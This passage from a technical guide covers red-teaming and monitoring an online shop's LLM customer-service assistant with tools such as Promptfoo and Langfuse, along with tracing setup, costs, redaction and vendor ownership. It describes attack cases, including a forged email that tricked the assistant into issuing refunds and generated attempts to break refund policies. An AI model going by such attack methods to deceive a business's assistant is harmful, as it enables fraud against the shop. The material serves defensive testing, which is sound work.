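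The analyst first saves both traces, since the shop deletes conversation text after 30 days. Someone then has to turn one of them into a test without copying a customer's personal details into a file that every engineer can read. They replace the name, address, card and order number with those of an invented customer, and give that customer a matching order in the test copy. They keep the forged email because it fooled the assistant, but replace the courier with an invented one.

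A person should read each case before it enters the test set, because automatic redaction can miss sensitive data. Promptfoo's redaction setting looks for words in field names, so it can hide a field called "authorization", but it doesn't search free text for a customer's address. It also doesn't cover the spans that Promptfoo creates for its built-in model connections, and those spans can include the whole request. The setting can hide too much as well, since the pattern "token" would match token counts along with secret tokens.

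Fixed dates can also make a test pass for the wrong reason. If a test gives the parcel's delivery date as 26 November, the 14-day limit for returns runs out on 10 December. From then on, the assistant may refuse the refund because it is too late, and the test will pass even if the assistant still accepts every forged email as genuine. The test copy should set the delivery date to nine days before each run.

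Before fixing the flaw, the team should run the redacted case several times against the version that failed. If the assistant never issues a refund, the redaction may have removed whatever caused the failure. Once the case reliably produces some refunds, the team can add it to the regression tests with the same kind of record as the laptop flaw, listing the incident as its source.

The red team can also learn from the incident, because the shop had tested for planted instructions but the forged email contains only a false claim. The testers can write a rule that a customer's own documents never override the delivery record, enter it in Promptfoo as a custom policy and have the tool generate attempts to break it, which might include a fake letter from a bank or a screenshot of a chat with another employee. If one works, the testers may have found a flaw before any fraudster has used it, and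 the analyst can search the live traces to check.

### Labelling test traffic

This testing can spoil the production records if nobody can tell it apart from real use. Suppose the shop runs 800 attacks every night against the live service, with up to ten attempts each. That adds up to 8,000 hostile test messages a day to about 100 real ones. At that maximum, a detector that catches 90% would flag 7,200 test messages and 90 real attacks. If real attacks doubled, the increase would be too small to see on a chart of detected attacks.

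At a million requests a day, the tests would barely affect the shop's average quality scores, but at a smaller company with 10,000 customer requests a day, the same tests would make up 44% of the traffic. If a judge rates 95% of replies to customers as helpful but only 20% of replies to attackers, the overall score would fall to about 62%, and an engineer might spend a morning looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

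A successful test can also look like an incident. If the laptop attack works one night, the alert on early refunds will wake the engineer on call, who may switch off refunds for everyone. After a few such nights, staff will start to assume that any alert at 2 a.m. is a test, and they could miss real fraud.

The simplest protection is to test a separate copy of the application that sends its traces to a separate project. When a test has to use the live service, every span should be labelled with the name of the test run. The label must also reach the refund service, so that the accounts team doesn't count test refunds as real ones. Dashboards, LLM judges and A/B tests can then exclude the labelled requests. Anyone who builds test sets from customers' conversations should exclude them too, or red-team attacks will end up in those sets as examples of real customer messages.

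When tracing is on, Promptfoo stores the trace identifier with each test result, along with an identifier for the whole run. If a suspicious trace is missing its label, an analyst can still check whether it came from a test by searching the results for its identifier before contacting anyone.

The shop's own systems must decide which requests get the label, based on the tester's login or a list of test accounts. If the assistant accepted any message with a "test" header, a fraudster could add the header to hide their requests from the dashboards. The public website should also ignore trace identifiers from customers' browsers and start its own traces, or outsiders could add their requests to someone else's trace.

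Labelled traffic should be filtered less strictly for alerts than for dashboards. If the shop discards every alert from this traffic, it can never check that an alert works. The security lead needs that check, because she has to see the laptop alert reach the fraud analyst before closing the finding. Test alerts can go to a separate channel on ordinary nights. For a planned drill, the shop can send one to the analyst in the normal way, with the label visible in the message.

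## What running several tools costs

The shop now uses Promptfoo to simulate attacks and Langfuse to record conversations. It probably also has an older service, such as Sentry or Datadog, that reports crashes and slow pages across the whole website. Somebody has to install each tool, pay for what it stores and the models it calls, and keep it working as the others change. Each one also holds another copy of some customers' data.

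### Two tools and one tracer provider

Installing a second tool can cause problems immediately. An application creates its spans through an object called a tracer provider, which passes each span to one or more processors. Each processor can send the span to a different platform. OpenTelemetry normally has one global provider per application, but many tools register one when they start, as OpenTelemetry's sample Python code does in a single line.

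Only the first global provider registered takes effect. According to *Double-Init Guard*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its telemetry library NeMo Lens, a second attempt to register one only logs a warning. Code can still create spans through the second provider, but those spans never leave the application. Spans from the global provider still arrive, so the team gets part of its data and sees no error. NVIDIA has since changed the library to stop with an error if it is set up twice.

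OpenTelemetry's warning is easy to overlook. *WARNING Overriding of current TracerProvider is not allowed*, a post on Arize's user forum, includes a log in which Phoenix makes its own provider the global default. The warning appears several lines later, after an unrelated message about missing machine-learning libraries.

Vendors make mistakes here too. In September 2025 HoneyHive, which sells a monitoring platform, found that its customers' model calls were missing from their traces. OpenTelemetry supplies a placeholder until an application registers a provider. HoneyHive's code did not recognise the placeholder, so it presumably treated the placeholder as a working provider and never registered its own. HoneyHive's *Post-Mortem* (2025) shows that engineers confirmed the fix about 15 minutes after writing it. They then found more than 85 places in the documentation that showed a broken way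 of connecting the tracing libraries, and added tests that call real services.

Spans can also reach the wrong tool, because when two tools attach processors to the same provider, each processor sees every span. LangWatch, another monitoring vendor, calls the result cross-contamination. Model calls appear in the general monitoring tool, and ordinary application traces appear in the LLM tool. At the shop, customers' conversations could appear in Datadog, where every engineer can read them. Atla also documents a conflict between tools that use the same library to record model calls.

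Some hosting services set up OpenTelemetry themselves, and tracing code that works on an engineer's laptop may then produce nothing once the application is live. Langfuse describes this problem with Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. The shop should therefore test its tracing in the live environment. After each release, it could send one request from a test account and check that the expected spans appear in both platforms.

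### Shared and isolated providers

Langfuse's documentation describes two remedies. A team can keep one shared provider, attach a processor for each platform, and filter what each processor sends. Or it can create an isolated provider that only Langfuse uses and leave the global one to the other tool.

| | Shared provider with filters | Isolated provider for Langfuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each platform receives | Whatever its filter lets through | Only the spans from its own provider |
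| How a span loses its parent | A filter drops the parent | The parent goes to the other platform |
| What may be missing | Spans from a library the filter doesn't recognise | Spans from libraries that always use the global provider |
| When it suits | The team wants to follow a request through the whole application | The two tools have nothing to share |

With a shared provider, the web framework may record a span for the customer's request, with the assistant's spans beneath it. Langfuse's filter normally drops web spans, so the assistant's first span becomes an orphan (a span without its parent) and appears at the top level. This is harmless unless the web span held something useful, such as the customer's account number. Langfuse advises copying such details onto its own spans.

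A gap in the middle of a trace does more damage. When the assistant calls the refund service over the network, the call may be recorded as an ordinary web span, with the refund service's spans nested under it. If the filter removes the web span, Langfuse shows the refund as a separate item, not connected to the conversation that caused it.

An isolated provider creates orphaned spans in a different way, because both providers still share OpenTelemetry's record of which span is active. The assistant's first span goes to Langfuse, but its parent, the web request span, goes to Datadog. When the assistant queries a database, the query span goes to Datadog, but its parent is in Langfuse.

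Isolation can also lose spans, because some libraries send them to the global provider even if the team has set up an isolated one elsewhere. For the Vercel AI SDK, for example, Langfuse tells developers to pass in the isolated provider manually.

Orphaned spans keep the original request's trace identifier, so Promptfoo can usually still fetch them. But the shop's tests wait for the span that covers the whole request to confirm that the trace has arrived. If that span comes from the web framework and a filter drops it, every attack will end in an error.

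Confident AI's *OpenTelemetry* describes a filter that avoids some of this by exporting AI-related spans together with their parents, even when a parent is a plain web request. A Langfuse user can partly achieve the same result by letting the outermost span through and blocking only deeper ones.

Both remedies can fail. In *Challenges Integrating Phoenix OSS with OpenTelemetry for Dual Backend Tracing*, another post on Arize's forum, a user tried to send traces to Phoenix and a second platform. The user found managing separate contexts by hand "much more complex and prone to errors", and some frameworks bypassed it. A single shared context worked well only if tracing started exactly when the agent's tasks did. This is one person's experience, but both failures fit the mechanisms above.

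The shop should choose the shared provider, because a fraud analyst needs to follow a refund from the chat to the payment. The shop can also send everything to one collector, which passes copies to each platform. The assistant then has one provider with one destination, which avoids conflicts between the tools. However, the filter in Langfuse's own library no longer applies to spans sent this way, so the shop has to filter them in the collector or pay to store them.

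### What a platform counts

Langfuse Cloud charges by the unit, and Langfuse's *Billable Units* gives the formula:

units = traces + observations + scores + facet summaries

Observations are roughly what OpenTelemetry calls spans, and facet summaries come from an optional feature that sorts conversations by topic. If a request produces three model spans and 12 web and database spans, the cost of forgetting to filter out those 12 depends on how the platform counts usage.

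| What the platform charges for | Units with only model spans | Units with every span | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each span | 3 | 15 | 5 times |
| Each trace and each span, as in Langfuse | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| Each trace, as in LangSmith | 1 | 1 | None |

LangChain counts a LangSmith trace as one unit, however many spans it contains. LangWatch's *What counts as a billable event* describes a charge per ingested event. Confident AI measures the volume of data instead, so long prompts cost more. The volume grows quickly because each model call's span usually contains the whole conversation so far. In the kettle request, the trace would store the shop's standing instructions three times.

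A usage limit can also leave a team without monitoring. Once a Confident AI project reaches its storage limit, the service rejects every new batch of data until the next billing cycle or until somebody raises the limit. The application retries for a while and then discards the data. If the shop's nightly attacks and customer traffic shared a project, a large test run could use up the storage and leave the fraud analyst with no new data to review. This is another reason to give the test copy its own project.

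Whether Langfuse users pay for unwanted spans depends largely on which version of its library they use. According to Langfuse's *Why do I see HTTP requests or database queries*, version 3 for Python and version 4 for JavaScript send every span they receive. The next major version of each drops most spans unrelated to models by default. A team that writes its own filter can accidentally remove this protection, because a custom filter replaces the default one unless the team combines them.

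### A monthly estimate for the shop

Langfuse publishes its prices, but the cost of the model calls depends on which models the shop uses. The estimate below is in US dollars and assumes round figures of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which are not any provider's list prices. If an average call has 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it costs $0.004.

The shop handles one million requests a day, or 30 million in a 30-day month. We assume the average request produces one trace with five spans: the whole request, a help-page search, two model calls and an order lookup. The trace and its spans count as six units. The shop filters out its web and database spans but keeps every trace. A code check scores the 50,000 requests a day that concern refunds, and an LLM judge scores a random 10,000 replies.

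The shop also sends up to 8,000 attack messages a night to its test copy and runs the 245-run release gate on 40 changes a month. Each of these tests also produces six units, which brings the total to 183.3 million.

Langfuse's *Pricing* lists 100,000 units a month in each paid plan and a charge of $8 per 100,000 after that, with volume discounts. *All Langfuse Plans & Pricing*, from the price-tracking site CostBench, lists the Pro plan at $199 a month and the discounted rates per 100,000 as $7 from one million units, $6.50 from 10 million and $6 from 50 million. The estimate assumes that these rates apply to Pro. The shop needs Pro rather than the $29 Core plan because it wants to delete conversations after 30 days, and Pro adds control over retention.

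| Item | Assumption | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Langfuse Pro | One subscription | $199 |
| Stored units | 183.3 million | $11,300 |
| Judge calls on live replies | 300,000 calls | $1,200 |
| Nightly attacks | 240,000 attempts, with four model calls each | $3,840 |
| Release gate | 9,800 runs, with three model calls each | $118 |
| Reading security alerts | 190 alerts a day, one minute each, at $50 an hour | $4,750 |
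| Total | | $21,407 |

Each attack uses four calls: one to write it, two by the assistant and one to grade the result. The figures in the table are based on a free Promptfoo licence and exclude engineers' time, taxes, the attack detector's computing costs and any charge for Datadog.

The assistant's own model calls would cost $240,000 a month at the same prices, and the software and model calls in the table add about 7% to that. For a shop of this size, the added cost is little reason to do without either tool.

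Some easy mistakes would greatly increase these costs. Storing 12 web and database spans with each request would add about $21,800 a month. Having the judge score every reply would cost $120,000 instead of $1,200. Copying all the traffic to a shadow run for a week would cost $56,000 in model calls, compared with $560 for copying 1%. The alert row is calculated for a detector that wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. If it flagged one in 100, reading the alerts would cost about $252,000 a month, more than running the assistant.

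Storage is the largest software cost, and Langfuse suggests keeping fewer traces to reduce it. If the shop kept every request about a refund and a random 10% of the rest, its stored units would cost about $1,960 instead of $11,300. But if a customer later complained about a wrong answer on returns, there would be a 90% chance that the shop hadn't kept the trace. The shop might accept that risk for simple questions about delivery times.

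The shop could also run the open-source version of Langfuse on its own servers, with no charge per unit. It would then need someone to maintain a large database, because the text of the model calls alone comes to roughly 770 GB a month at about four bytes a token. Each additional platform that receives a full copy has to store the same amount again.

A smaller company with 10,000 requests a day and the same tests would pay Langfuse about $435 a month, even if its judge scored one reply in ten. The nightly attacks would still cost $3,840 a month, more than the $2,400 for the assistant's own model calls. Monitoring costs grow with traffic, but the number of attacks depends on how thorough the team wants to be. This company could run the full set once a week for about $550 a month and test only its refund rules on the other nights.

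The token prices are the least reliable part of the estimate. If they fell by 90%, the attacks, the judge and the release gate would together cost about $520 a month, but the shop would still pay $11,300 for storage.

### Keeping the tools in step

The engineers' time is harder to estimate. At $100 an hour, the shop's engineers could spend 115 hours a month on upkeep before their time cost as much as Langfuse. At the smaller company, it would take less than five hours, so a small team's choice of tools should probably depend more on upkeep than on the subscription price.

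Much of the work comes from changes in what each product records. LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* explains that from version 1.81.0, its router stores each request and response on the outermost span by default instead of creating a separate span. If an alert counted the old spans, its count would drop to zero after the upgrade, although a setting brings them back. Token counts can also disappear. Langfuse calculates costs from particular attributes, so a trace arrives without a cost if a library names them differently or adds them after the span has closed.

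Confident AI handles this by accepting several generations of attribute names, including the old `gen_ai.system`, which one of LangWatch's current code samples uses. This saves customers work, but it can hide a mismatch that breaks an alert in another tool.

Upgrades can also have side effects. Promptfoo can fetch traces without a long delay only if the assistant uses a recent version of Langfuse's library or sends OpenTelemetry data with the version 4 header. If the shop runs its own Langfuse server, that must be version 4 too. If the shop upgrades from version 3 of the Python library so that Promptfoo can read traces sooner, the new default filter removes the web and database spans. This lowers the monthly bill, but any dashboard that relied on those spans goes blank.

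Tracing can also fail without stopping a test. If Promptfoo's built-in receiver can't start, perhaps because another program is using its port, Promptfoo by default logs the problem and runs the tests without traces. The shop should turn on the setting that makes Promptfoo abort the run instead.

The shop also has to maintain two sets of tests. The 14-day returns rule appears in Promptfoo's description of the assistant, in its custom policy and in the expected answers of several regression tests. It also appears in the instructions for Langfuse's judge. If the shop extends the limit to 30 days for Christmas without updating the judge, the judge will mark correct answers as wrong, the score will fall, and somebody will soon find out why. If the judge's instructions still say 30 days when the limit returns to 14 in January, it will mark answers that allow late refunds as correct, and no alert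 will fire. The shop could avoid both errors by keeping its policies in one file and building both tools' settings from it, as long as somebody checks the file.

Two judges will disagree even if they are equally good. Suppose each one catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 3% of good ones, 5% of replies are bad, and the judges' errors are independent. They will then disagree on

0.05 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.95 × (2 × 0.03 × 0.97)

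of the replies, or about 7.1%. If both scored the shop's daily sample of 10,000 replies, they would disagree on more than 700, and about three-quarters of those replies would be fine. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the number, but they may also work from different instructions, which increases it. Nobody has time to settle 700 disputes a day. The shop should choose one judge for each decision and use the other only as an occasional check on a sample that people have labelled.

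A judge's scores can also change when the software around it changes. DeepEval's *2026* (2026), the changelog of an open-source evaluation library from Confident AI, has several examples. Until January, the library's relevance test could treat a blank answer as fully relevant. A release in the spring stopped simultaneous evaluations from overwriting each other's scores. Until version 4.3.4 in November, a team that tightened the scoring guide for one kind of judge could still get the old scores, because the library reused saved results.

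These are ordinary bugs, and a project that documents them openly is probably safer to use than one that doesn't. But a team that upgraded both DeepEval and its own assistant in the same week could not tell which upgrade had changed the score. The shop should keep a few hundred old replies and score them again after each upgrade of a grading tool. Any change in those scores must come from the grader, because the replies are the same.

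### Redaction in one tool and copies in another

By this stage, the same conversation may be in more places than the shop's privacy notice mentions.

| Place | What it may hold |
| --- | --- |
| Langfuse | Conversations, order details and the results of tool calls |
| The judge's model provider | The conversations in the daily sample |
| Datadog, with a shared provider | Another copy of the model calls |
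| Promptfoo's local database | Full test requests and replies, including cases based on real incidents |
| The service that runs the release gate | Access keys for the other tools |

If each of these five places had a 1% chance of a breach each year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 4.9%. The true rates are unknown and surely differ, but the total risk rises with each place the shop adds. Deletion also becomes harder. The shop deletes conversations from Langfuse after 30 days, but that doesn't delete the copy in Datadog. Promptfoo keeps its traces indefinitely unless the team configures storage for them.

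Redaction usually covers only the tool where it was set up. With a shared provider, each processor receives the original span, so a rule that removes card numbers from the data sent to Langfuse leaves them in the copy sent to Datadog. Promptfoo masks common types of credentials when it displays or exports a trace, but the originals can remain in its local database.

A redaction rule can also fail outright. DeepEval's *2025* (2025) records that version 3.7.1, released in November 2025, fixed a tracing fault. Teams could supply a function to mask sensitive text, but the library discarded the function's result, so the trace kept the text it was supposed to hide. The function ran without an error and would have passed a test on its own.

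Too much redaction also causes problems. Pydantic's monitoring tool, Logfire, removes values that look sensitive, and "session" is one of the words that trigger removal. Langfuse warns that this can replace its session identifiers with a notice that Logfire has scrubbed them. Every affected conversation would then have the same identifier, and the shop could no longer tell which messages belonged together. Once someone notices the problem, the shop can fix it by adding an exception for those fields.

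The shop should remove sensitive text before the data is sent to the separate platforms, either in the assistant's code or in the collector. It should then check that the removal worked. A tester can pose as a customer with an unusual surname and a made-up card number, talk to the test copy, and search for both in every place listed in the table. If either appears where it shouldn't, the tester has found a gap that the configuration files wouldn't show.

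Access keys need similar care. A monitoring library inside the assistant runs with the assistant's permissions, so a malicious release could read the key for the refund service. If the assistant sends its spans through a collector, it needs only OpenTelemetry's standard library, and the collector can hold the keys for the vendors' platforms. The shop can also pin the versions of its tools and wait a few days before installing new ones. Waiting would also delay fixes like the one for DeepEval's masking fault, so security fixes should skip the wait once someone has read the changes.

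### Isolating the test copy

The shop's test copy uses invented customers and no real money, but an attack on it can still do harm if it is connected to live services. If the copy can send real emails, an attack that extracts an order record might email it to an address that the attacking model made up, which might belong to a real person. Telling the assistant's model that it is in a test doesn't prevent this, because the shop's code runs any tool call the model requests.

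The test copy therefore needs its own set of keys and an email tool that only writes to a log. It also needs a network rule that blocks every outgoing connection except the few the tests require. These would include connections to the model provider, Langfuse and the service that writes Promptfoo's attacks.

Each extra tool makes that list longer. DeepEval, for instance, sends usage data to PostHog, an analytics company, unless the team turns this off. According to DeepEval's *Data Privacy*, the data includes the names of the metrics used, a random identifier and the public IP address, but no test results or other personal information. Sending this data is a minor concern compared with the danger that an engineer sees an unexplained blocked connection, assumes it is breaking the tests, and opens the whole network to clear the error.

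Test data can also leak into the records the team uses to monitor its customers. DeepEval's developers had to change their test setup in November to stop it from exporting traces. At the shop, a test copy with the wrong Langfuse key would fill the fraud analyst's project with records of successful attacks.

An engineer can't confirm any of this by reading the settings, because a hosting service may add its own connections, as Amazon's does with tracing. The shop should check from inside the test copy. Before each run, a short script can try to open an ordinary website and the live refund service, and cancel the attacks if either responds. It can also confirm that the Langfuse key belongs to the test project. This takes a few seconds and would catch a firewall rule that someone relaxed and forgot to restore.

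## One platform or several specialised tools

A team could avoid much of this upkeep by buying one product that sends the attacks, runs the tests and monitors live traffic. The team would then depend on one supplier for all three, and several suppliers in this market have changed owners in 2026.

### The case for one platform

Confident AI sells such a product, and its co-founder, Ip, makes the fullest case for it in *Top 6 AI Testing Platforms for All-in-One Evals, Observability, and Red Teaming*. Ip imagines an assistant that leaks the name of an internal document. An engineer finds the trace in one tool, a colleague searches a second for a test that should have caught the leak, and someone in security checks a third to see whether the last red-team run covered it. They take two days to agree on a fix, and even then nobody is sure that all three tools reflect it.

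On a single platform, the three records share an identifier. A failed attack becomes a regression test, a release gate and an alert without custom code, and live conversations keep the test sets up to date. Product managers and security staff view incidents in the same place.

The argument is strongest where findings pass from one person to another. Suppose each finding at the shop needs four hand-offs: to the test file, the release gate, the alert and the fraud analyst. If staff complete each hand-off 95% of the time, nearly one finding in five (1 − 0.95⁴) will miss at least one.

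However, the shop already has some of these benefits. Promptfoo and Langfuse can match their records using the trace identifier in an HTTP header, so the main advantage of a single platform would be not having to maintain that connection.

Automatically turning every flag into a regression test is risky. When few attacks succeed, most flags are false, even from a fairly good grader. The platform would add many tests for failures that never happened, and the same grader might then block good releases because of them. Somebody still has to confirm each finding, so at least one hand-off remains.

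Ip also wants one definition of each metric across testing and monitoring. This would keep the shop from changing its returns limit in one tool and forgetting the other. But a judge that grades both the attacks and the live replies can miss the same failure in both. The shop should use the same policy text for testing and monitoring, but different judges where it can.

Getting red teaming and monitoring on a single bill from Confident AI requires its Enterprise plan, which has no public price. The plans with public prices, $19.99 and $49.99 per seat a month, don't include red teaming.

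### The case for several tools

Ip concedes that a dedicated red-teaming vendor will always offer more depth in its own field. That is plausible, but the vendors' numbers don't prove it, because each vendor decides for itself what counts as a separate attack. Confident AI and Promptfoo both advertise more than 50 vulnerabilities. Dreadnode, a specialist, advertises more than 70 attack strategies and 600 ways of transforming them, according to Agent Security Index.

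Release dates provide a little more evidence. DeepTeam, the open-source red-teaming library that Ip created, had its latest release in November 2025, although its developers were still changing the code in October 2026. In the same comparison, Promptfoo's latest release was two weeks old. This evidence is also weak, because Confident AI's paid product may be well ahead of its free library.

The shop could find out by putting 20 flaws it has already fixed, such as the laptop refund, back into a test copy. It could then run each candidate tool on the copy for a day and count the flaws each one finds. A difference of one or two would mean little, but a tool that found 15 would clearly suit the shop better than one that found five.

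The second advantage of specialised tools is that a team can replace one without replacing the rest. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform, its store of reusable prompts and its Agent Builder. OpenAI announced all three shutdowns on 3 June, so a team that had built its agent, prompts and tests there had just under six months to move everything.

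OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement for Evals. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells teams to recreate each evaluation by hand and check any rebuilt grader before relying on it. In *Deprecation notice*, a user named cboisen had read about a button that would export a ready-made Promptfoo file but could not find it.

A late migration may go unnoticed. Gonzales (2026) warns in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than one that failed, especially if the release process still reports a pass. The shop's rule that nearly all tests must finish would catch this.

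The third advantage is that the testing tool can be owned by a different company from the one supplying the system being tested. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo has made this harder.

### Moving a test suite from Promptfoo to Langfuse

Langfuse's guide to moving tests out of Promptfoo shows how replaceable a specialised tool is. Its example tests a support agent with two questions. The reply about passwords must contain "reset link", the reply about refunds must contain "30 days", and an LLM judge checks that both replies are polite and offer a concrete next step.

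| In Promptfoo | In Langfuse | Work for the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and expected phrases | Items in a dataset | Copy them |
| Prompts | Langfuse's prompt store | Copy them; Promptfoo can still load them from there |
| Fixed checks, such as "contains" | Short functions | Write code |
| The judge's criteria | A judge function, or a judge that Langfuse runs | Reuse the wording and recheck the verdicts |
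| A grid of every prompt with every model | One run for each combination | Write a loop |
| The release gate | A script that raises an error | Write code |
| Weights and thresholds for single checks | No direct equivalent | Redesign the scoring |
| Past results | An archive | Rerun the tests for a new baseline |

The test data therefore carries over almost unchanged, but most of the grading setup has to be redone. OpenAI's guide for leaving Evals supports the same conclusion. A team that keeps its questions, expected answers and grading criteria in plain files can change tools fairly easily, provided it is prepared to replace the graders.

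In return, the team gets a full trace for every test, and it can turn live conversations into new tests and score both with the same judge. Langfuse also says that its tests run the application's own code, including retrieval and tools, rather than just calling the model. This understates what Promptfoo can do, since it can also send its tests to a complete application.

The guide's sample code also weakens the original tests. In Promptfoo, a rude reply would fail its test and stop the release. The new gate checks only for the expected phrases, so it would let the same reply through. It also accepts a pass rate of 90%, whereas Promptfoo's default is 100%, so 20 of the shop's 200 tests could fail without stopping the release.

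If someone forgets to copy an expected phrase, the sample check looks for an empty string, which every reply contains, so that test can never fail.

Langfuse's checklist includes confirming that the phrases were moved and that a deliberately broken prompt stops the release. Those are good checks, but the working tests would fail on the broken prompt and stop the release even if other tests can never fail. The shop could instead replace the assistant with a program that answers "banana" to everything, then confirm that every individual test fails. Tests that look for a forbidden phrase would need a reply that contains it.

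The guide advises teams to keep Promptfoo for red teaming because Langfuse has no equivalent. It says teams commonly do this, though it gives no figures. The table covers tests with known questions and answers. A red-team run also needs something to invent attacks and revise them after each reply, which a dataset cannot do.

Langfuse gains from the move, mainly because a customer whose prompts, tests and judges are all in Langfuse will find it harder to leave. The extra storage would bring in very little, since the shop's 9,800 gate runs a month would cost less than $10. The guide is still fairly candid, listing what teams give up and calling Promptfoo a reasonable choice for those who need only a test runner.

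### Who owns the tools now

Four deals from 2026 illustrate the change.

| Buyer | Company | Main business | State of the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Evaluation and red teaming | Announced 9 March, since completed |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Red teaming and guardrails | Announced 4 August, since completed |
| Dynatrace | Arize | Monitoring and evaluation | Announced 13 August, completed by 2 October |
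| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Red teaming | Agreed 3 November, not closed on 9 November |

Cisco has also announced a deal for Galileo, and Langfuse now belongs to ClickHouse, the company whose database it uses to store traces.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported the purchase of Enkrypt AI by Anaconda, a distributor of data science software, as complete on 5 August. In November, Enkrypt AI still had its own price list, which ranged from a free plan to $1,499 a month. It was the only one of the six commercial products in Agent Security Index's comparison to publish prices.

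Companies that acquire a tool usually promise to keep it going. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Promptfoo deal, it said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and keep developing the open-source project. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, went further in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promising to support a diverse range of providers and models. TechInformed noted at the time that neither company had disclosed the price or a timetable for the integration.

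OpenAI has kept these promises so far, as far as an outsider can check. Promptfoo is still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. It also still works with models from Anthropic, Amazon and others. OpenAI has also made Promptfoo more central to its business. It retired Evals in Promptfoo's favour and now offers large customers a managed red-teaming service while recommending Promptfoo as the open-source option.

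The MIT licence gives users only partial protection, because part of Promptfoo is a hosted service. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the plugins that need the company's servers. They include the plugins that test for instructions planted in retrieved documents and for access to other people's records, two of the shop's main risks. If OpenAI closed that service, anyone could still copy the program, but the shop would have to replace some of its most useful attacks.

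Promptfoo says its free Community version is also limited to 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is one request to the system under test. The shop's nightly attacks send up to 240,000 a month. The estimate of the shop's monthly bill was based on a free licence, so the actual bill would be higher by whatever OpenAI charges for the extra probes.

### Is an acquired platform one product?

Dynatrace sells software that monitors applications and servers. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay about $915 million for Arize, including roughly $815 million in cash. The aim is to trace a bad answer to its cause, which may be a slow database or a changed data source rather than the model. *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reports that the deal closed on 2 October.

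Before the deal closed, Dynatrace promised to support Phoenix and help maintain OpenInference, Arize's open specification for AI traces. It also said that both would continue to operate independently and that nothing would change immediately for customers. That reassures existing users but delays integration for buyers who want a single product. Two months after the deal closed, it is too early to judge either promise.

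According to NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026), merging Arize's platform into Dynatrace's will take sustained work over several product cycles because Arize built it separately, with its own data model and user interface. A shallow integration would leave customers with two connected but separate products. NAND Research is still confident that Dynatrace will succeed, given the company's record with smaller acquisitions. NAND Research does business with technology companies, possibly including those it discusses, which is a reason to give its warnings more weight than its praise.

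Ip, a competitor, points out that Arize has no red-teaming function of its own, so even if the merger went perfectly, the combined company's customers would probably still need a second tool to run test attacks.

A buyer can test a platform's integration in an hour. The buyer could ask the vendor to turn one failed attack into a regression test and a live alert, without exporting a file or copying an identifier. The buyer could then delete the attack conversation and search for it in every part of the product. If it still appears anywhere, the platform has at least two data stores, despite its single login.

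### Does it matter who owns the tester?

If the shop rents its model from OpenAI and tests it with Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, OpenAI would lose business if the results were bad enough. If the shop used Anthropic's model instead, OpenAI might gain from bad results.

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that companies using several providers' models may turn to testing vendors that no model company owns, such as SPLX. Promptfoo still works with rival models, so the paper describes the problem as one of buyers' trust, and it gives no example of biased results. SPLX is owned by Zscaler, a security company whose main business is not selling models.

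OpenAI accepts the general principle for its own systems. In November it began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Ownership of the tool hardly matters for the shop's refunds, because code that reads the payment records will give the same verdict whoever wrote the attack. It matters more when a judge has to decide whether a reply was harmful, or when a company uses the results to choose between OpenAI's model and a rival's. In those cases, the company can have a judge from another provider grade the replies and repeat part of the test with Microsoft's PyRIT or NVIDIA's Garak, though both of those companies have their own interests in AI, which differ from OpenAI's.

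Independent ownership also doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Yang's tests, judges from different companies missed many of the same dangerous actions.

Confidentiality may be the more practical worry. Without an OpenAI key or login, Promptfoo by default sends the application's description, and the prompts and replies that need grading, to its own servers. A company that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals would then be showing OpenAI where its application is weak. The company can reduce this exposure by choosing another provider for generation and grading, but the hosted plugins will still need Promptfoo's servers.

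### How to choose

The first two steps below can rule a product out, so they come before the matters of convenience.

1. **Data location.** List where conversations may go by law, contract and company policy. Reject any tool that cannot comply, and check the attack generator and the judge as well as the trace store.
2. **Risk of the application's actions.** Write down the worst thing the application can do in one request. If it can move money, change records or reveal private data, use a dedicated red-teaming tool and a tester from outside the product team. If it can only give a wrong answer, occasional scans with a free tool may be enough.
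3. **Existing contracts.** Find out whether the company's present monitoring product can store whole conversations and score them. If so, try it on a month of traffic before buying another.
4. **Team size.** Estimate the hours each remaining tool will need, and keep the smallest set that satisfies the first two steps.
5. **A way out.** Before signing, export a week of traces and 20 tests, and load them into another product.

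If a small team can't maintain the tools its application needs, it should make the application less dangerous instead of running tests whose results nobody reads. For example, it could have a person approve every refund.

The last step matters because any choice is likely to be temporary. NAND Research expects companies to revisit this year's decisions within 18 to 24 months.

### A five-person start-up

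A hypothetical start-up sells accounting software. Its assistant uses public help pages to answer 2,000 questions a day and cannot see customers' accounts. The company may store conversations with an ordinary cloud provider and has no monitoring contract.

The start-up should put quality first because the worst outcome is a wrong answer about tax, which could still be expensive. It needs one platform for traces, judges and regression tests. Langfuse's Core plan would cost about $50 a month at six units per request. Five seats on Confident AI's Starter plan would cost $100, plus any storage charges, and would not include red teaming.

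The start-up can test for attacks by running Promptfoo's free version before major changes. A run of 300 attacks with up to ten attempts each uses at most 3,000 probes, so the monthly allowance covers three runs. The start-up doesn't need to connect the two tools, because an engineer can read the results, confirm the few real failures and add them to the regression tests by hand in an afternoon.

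This is close to using a single platform, since only one product runs continuously. The start-up should reconsider this setup when it gives the assistant access to customers' accounts, because a planted instruction could then expose a customer's finances.

### A bank

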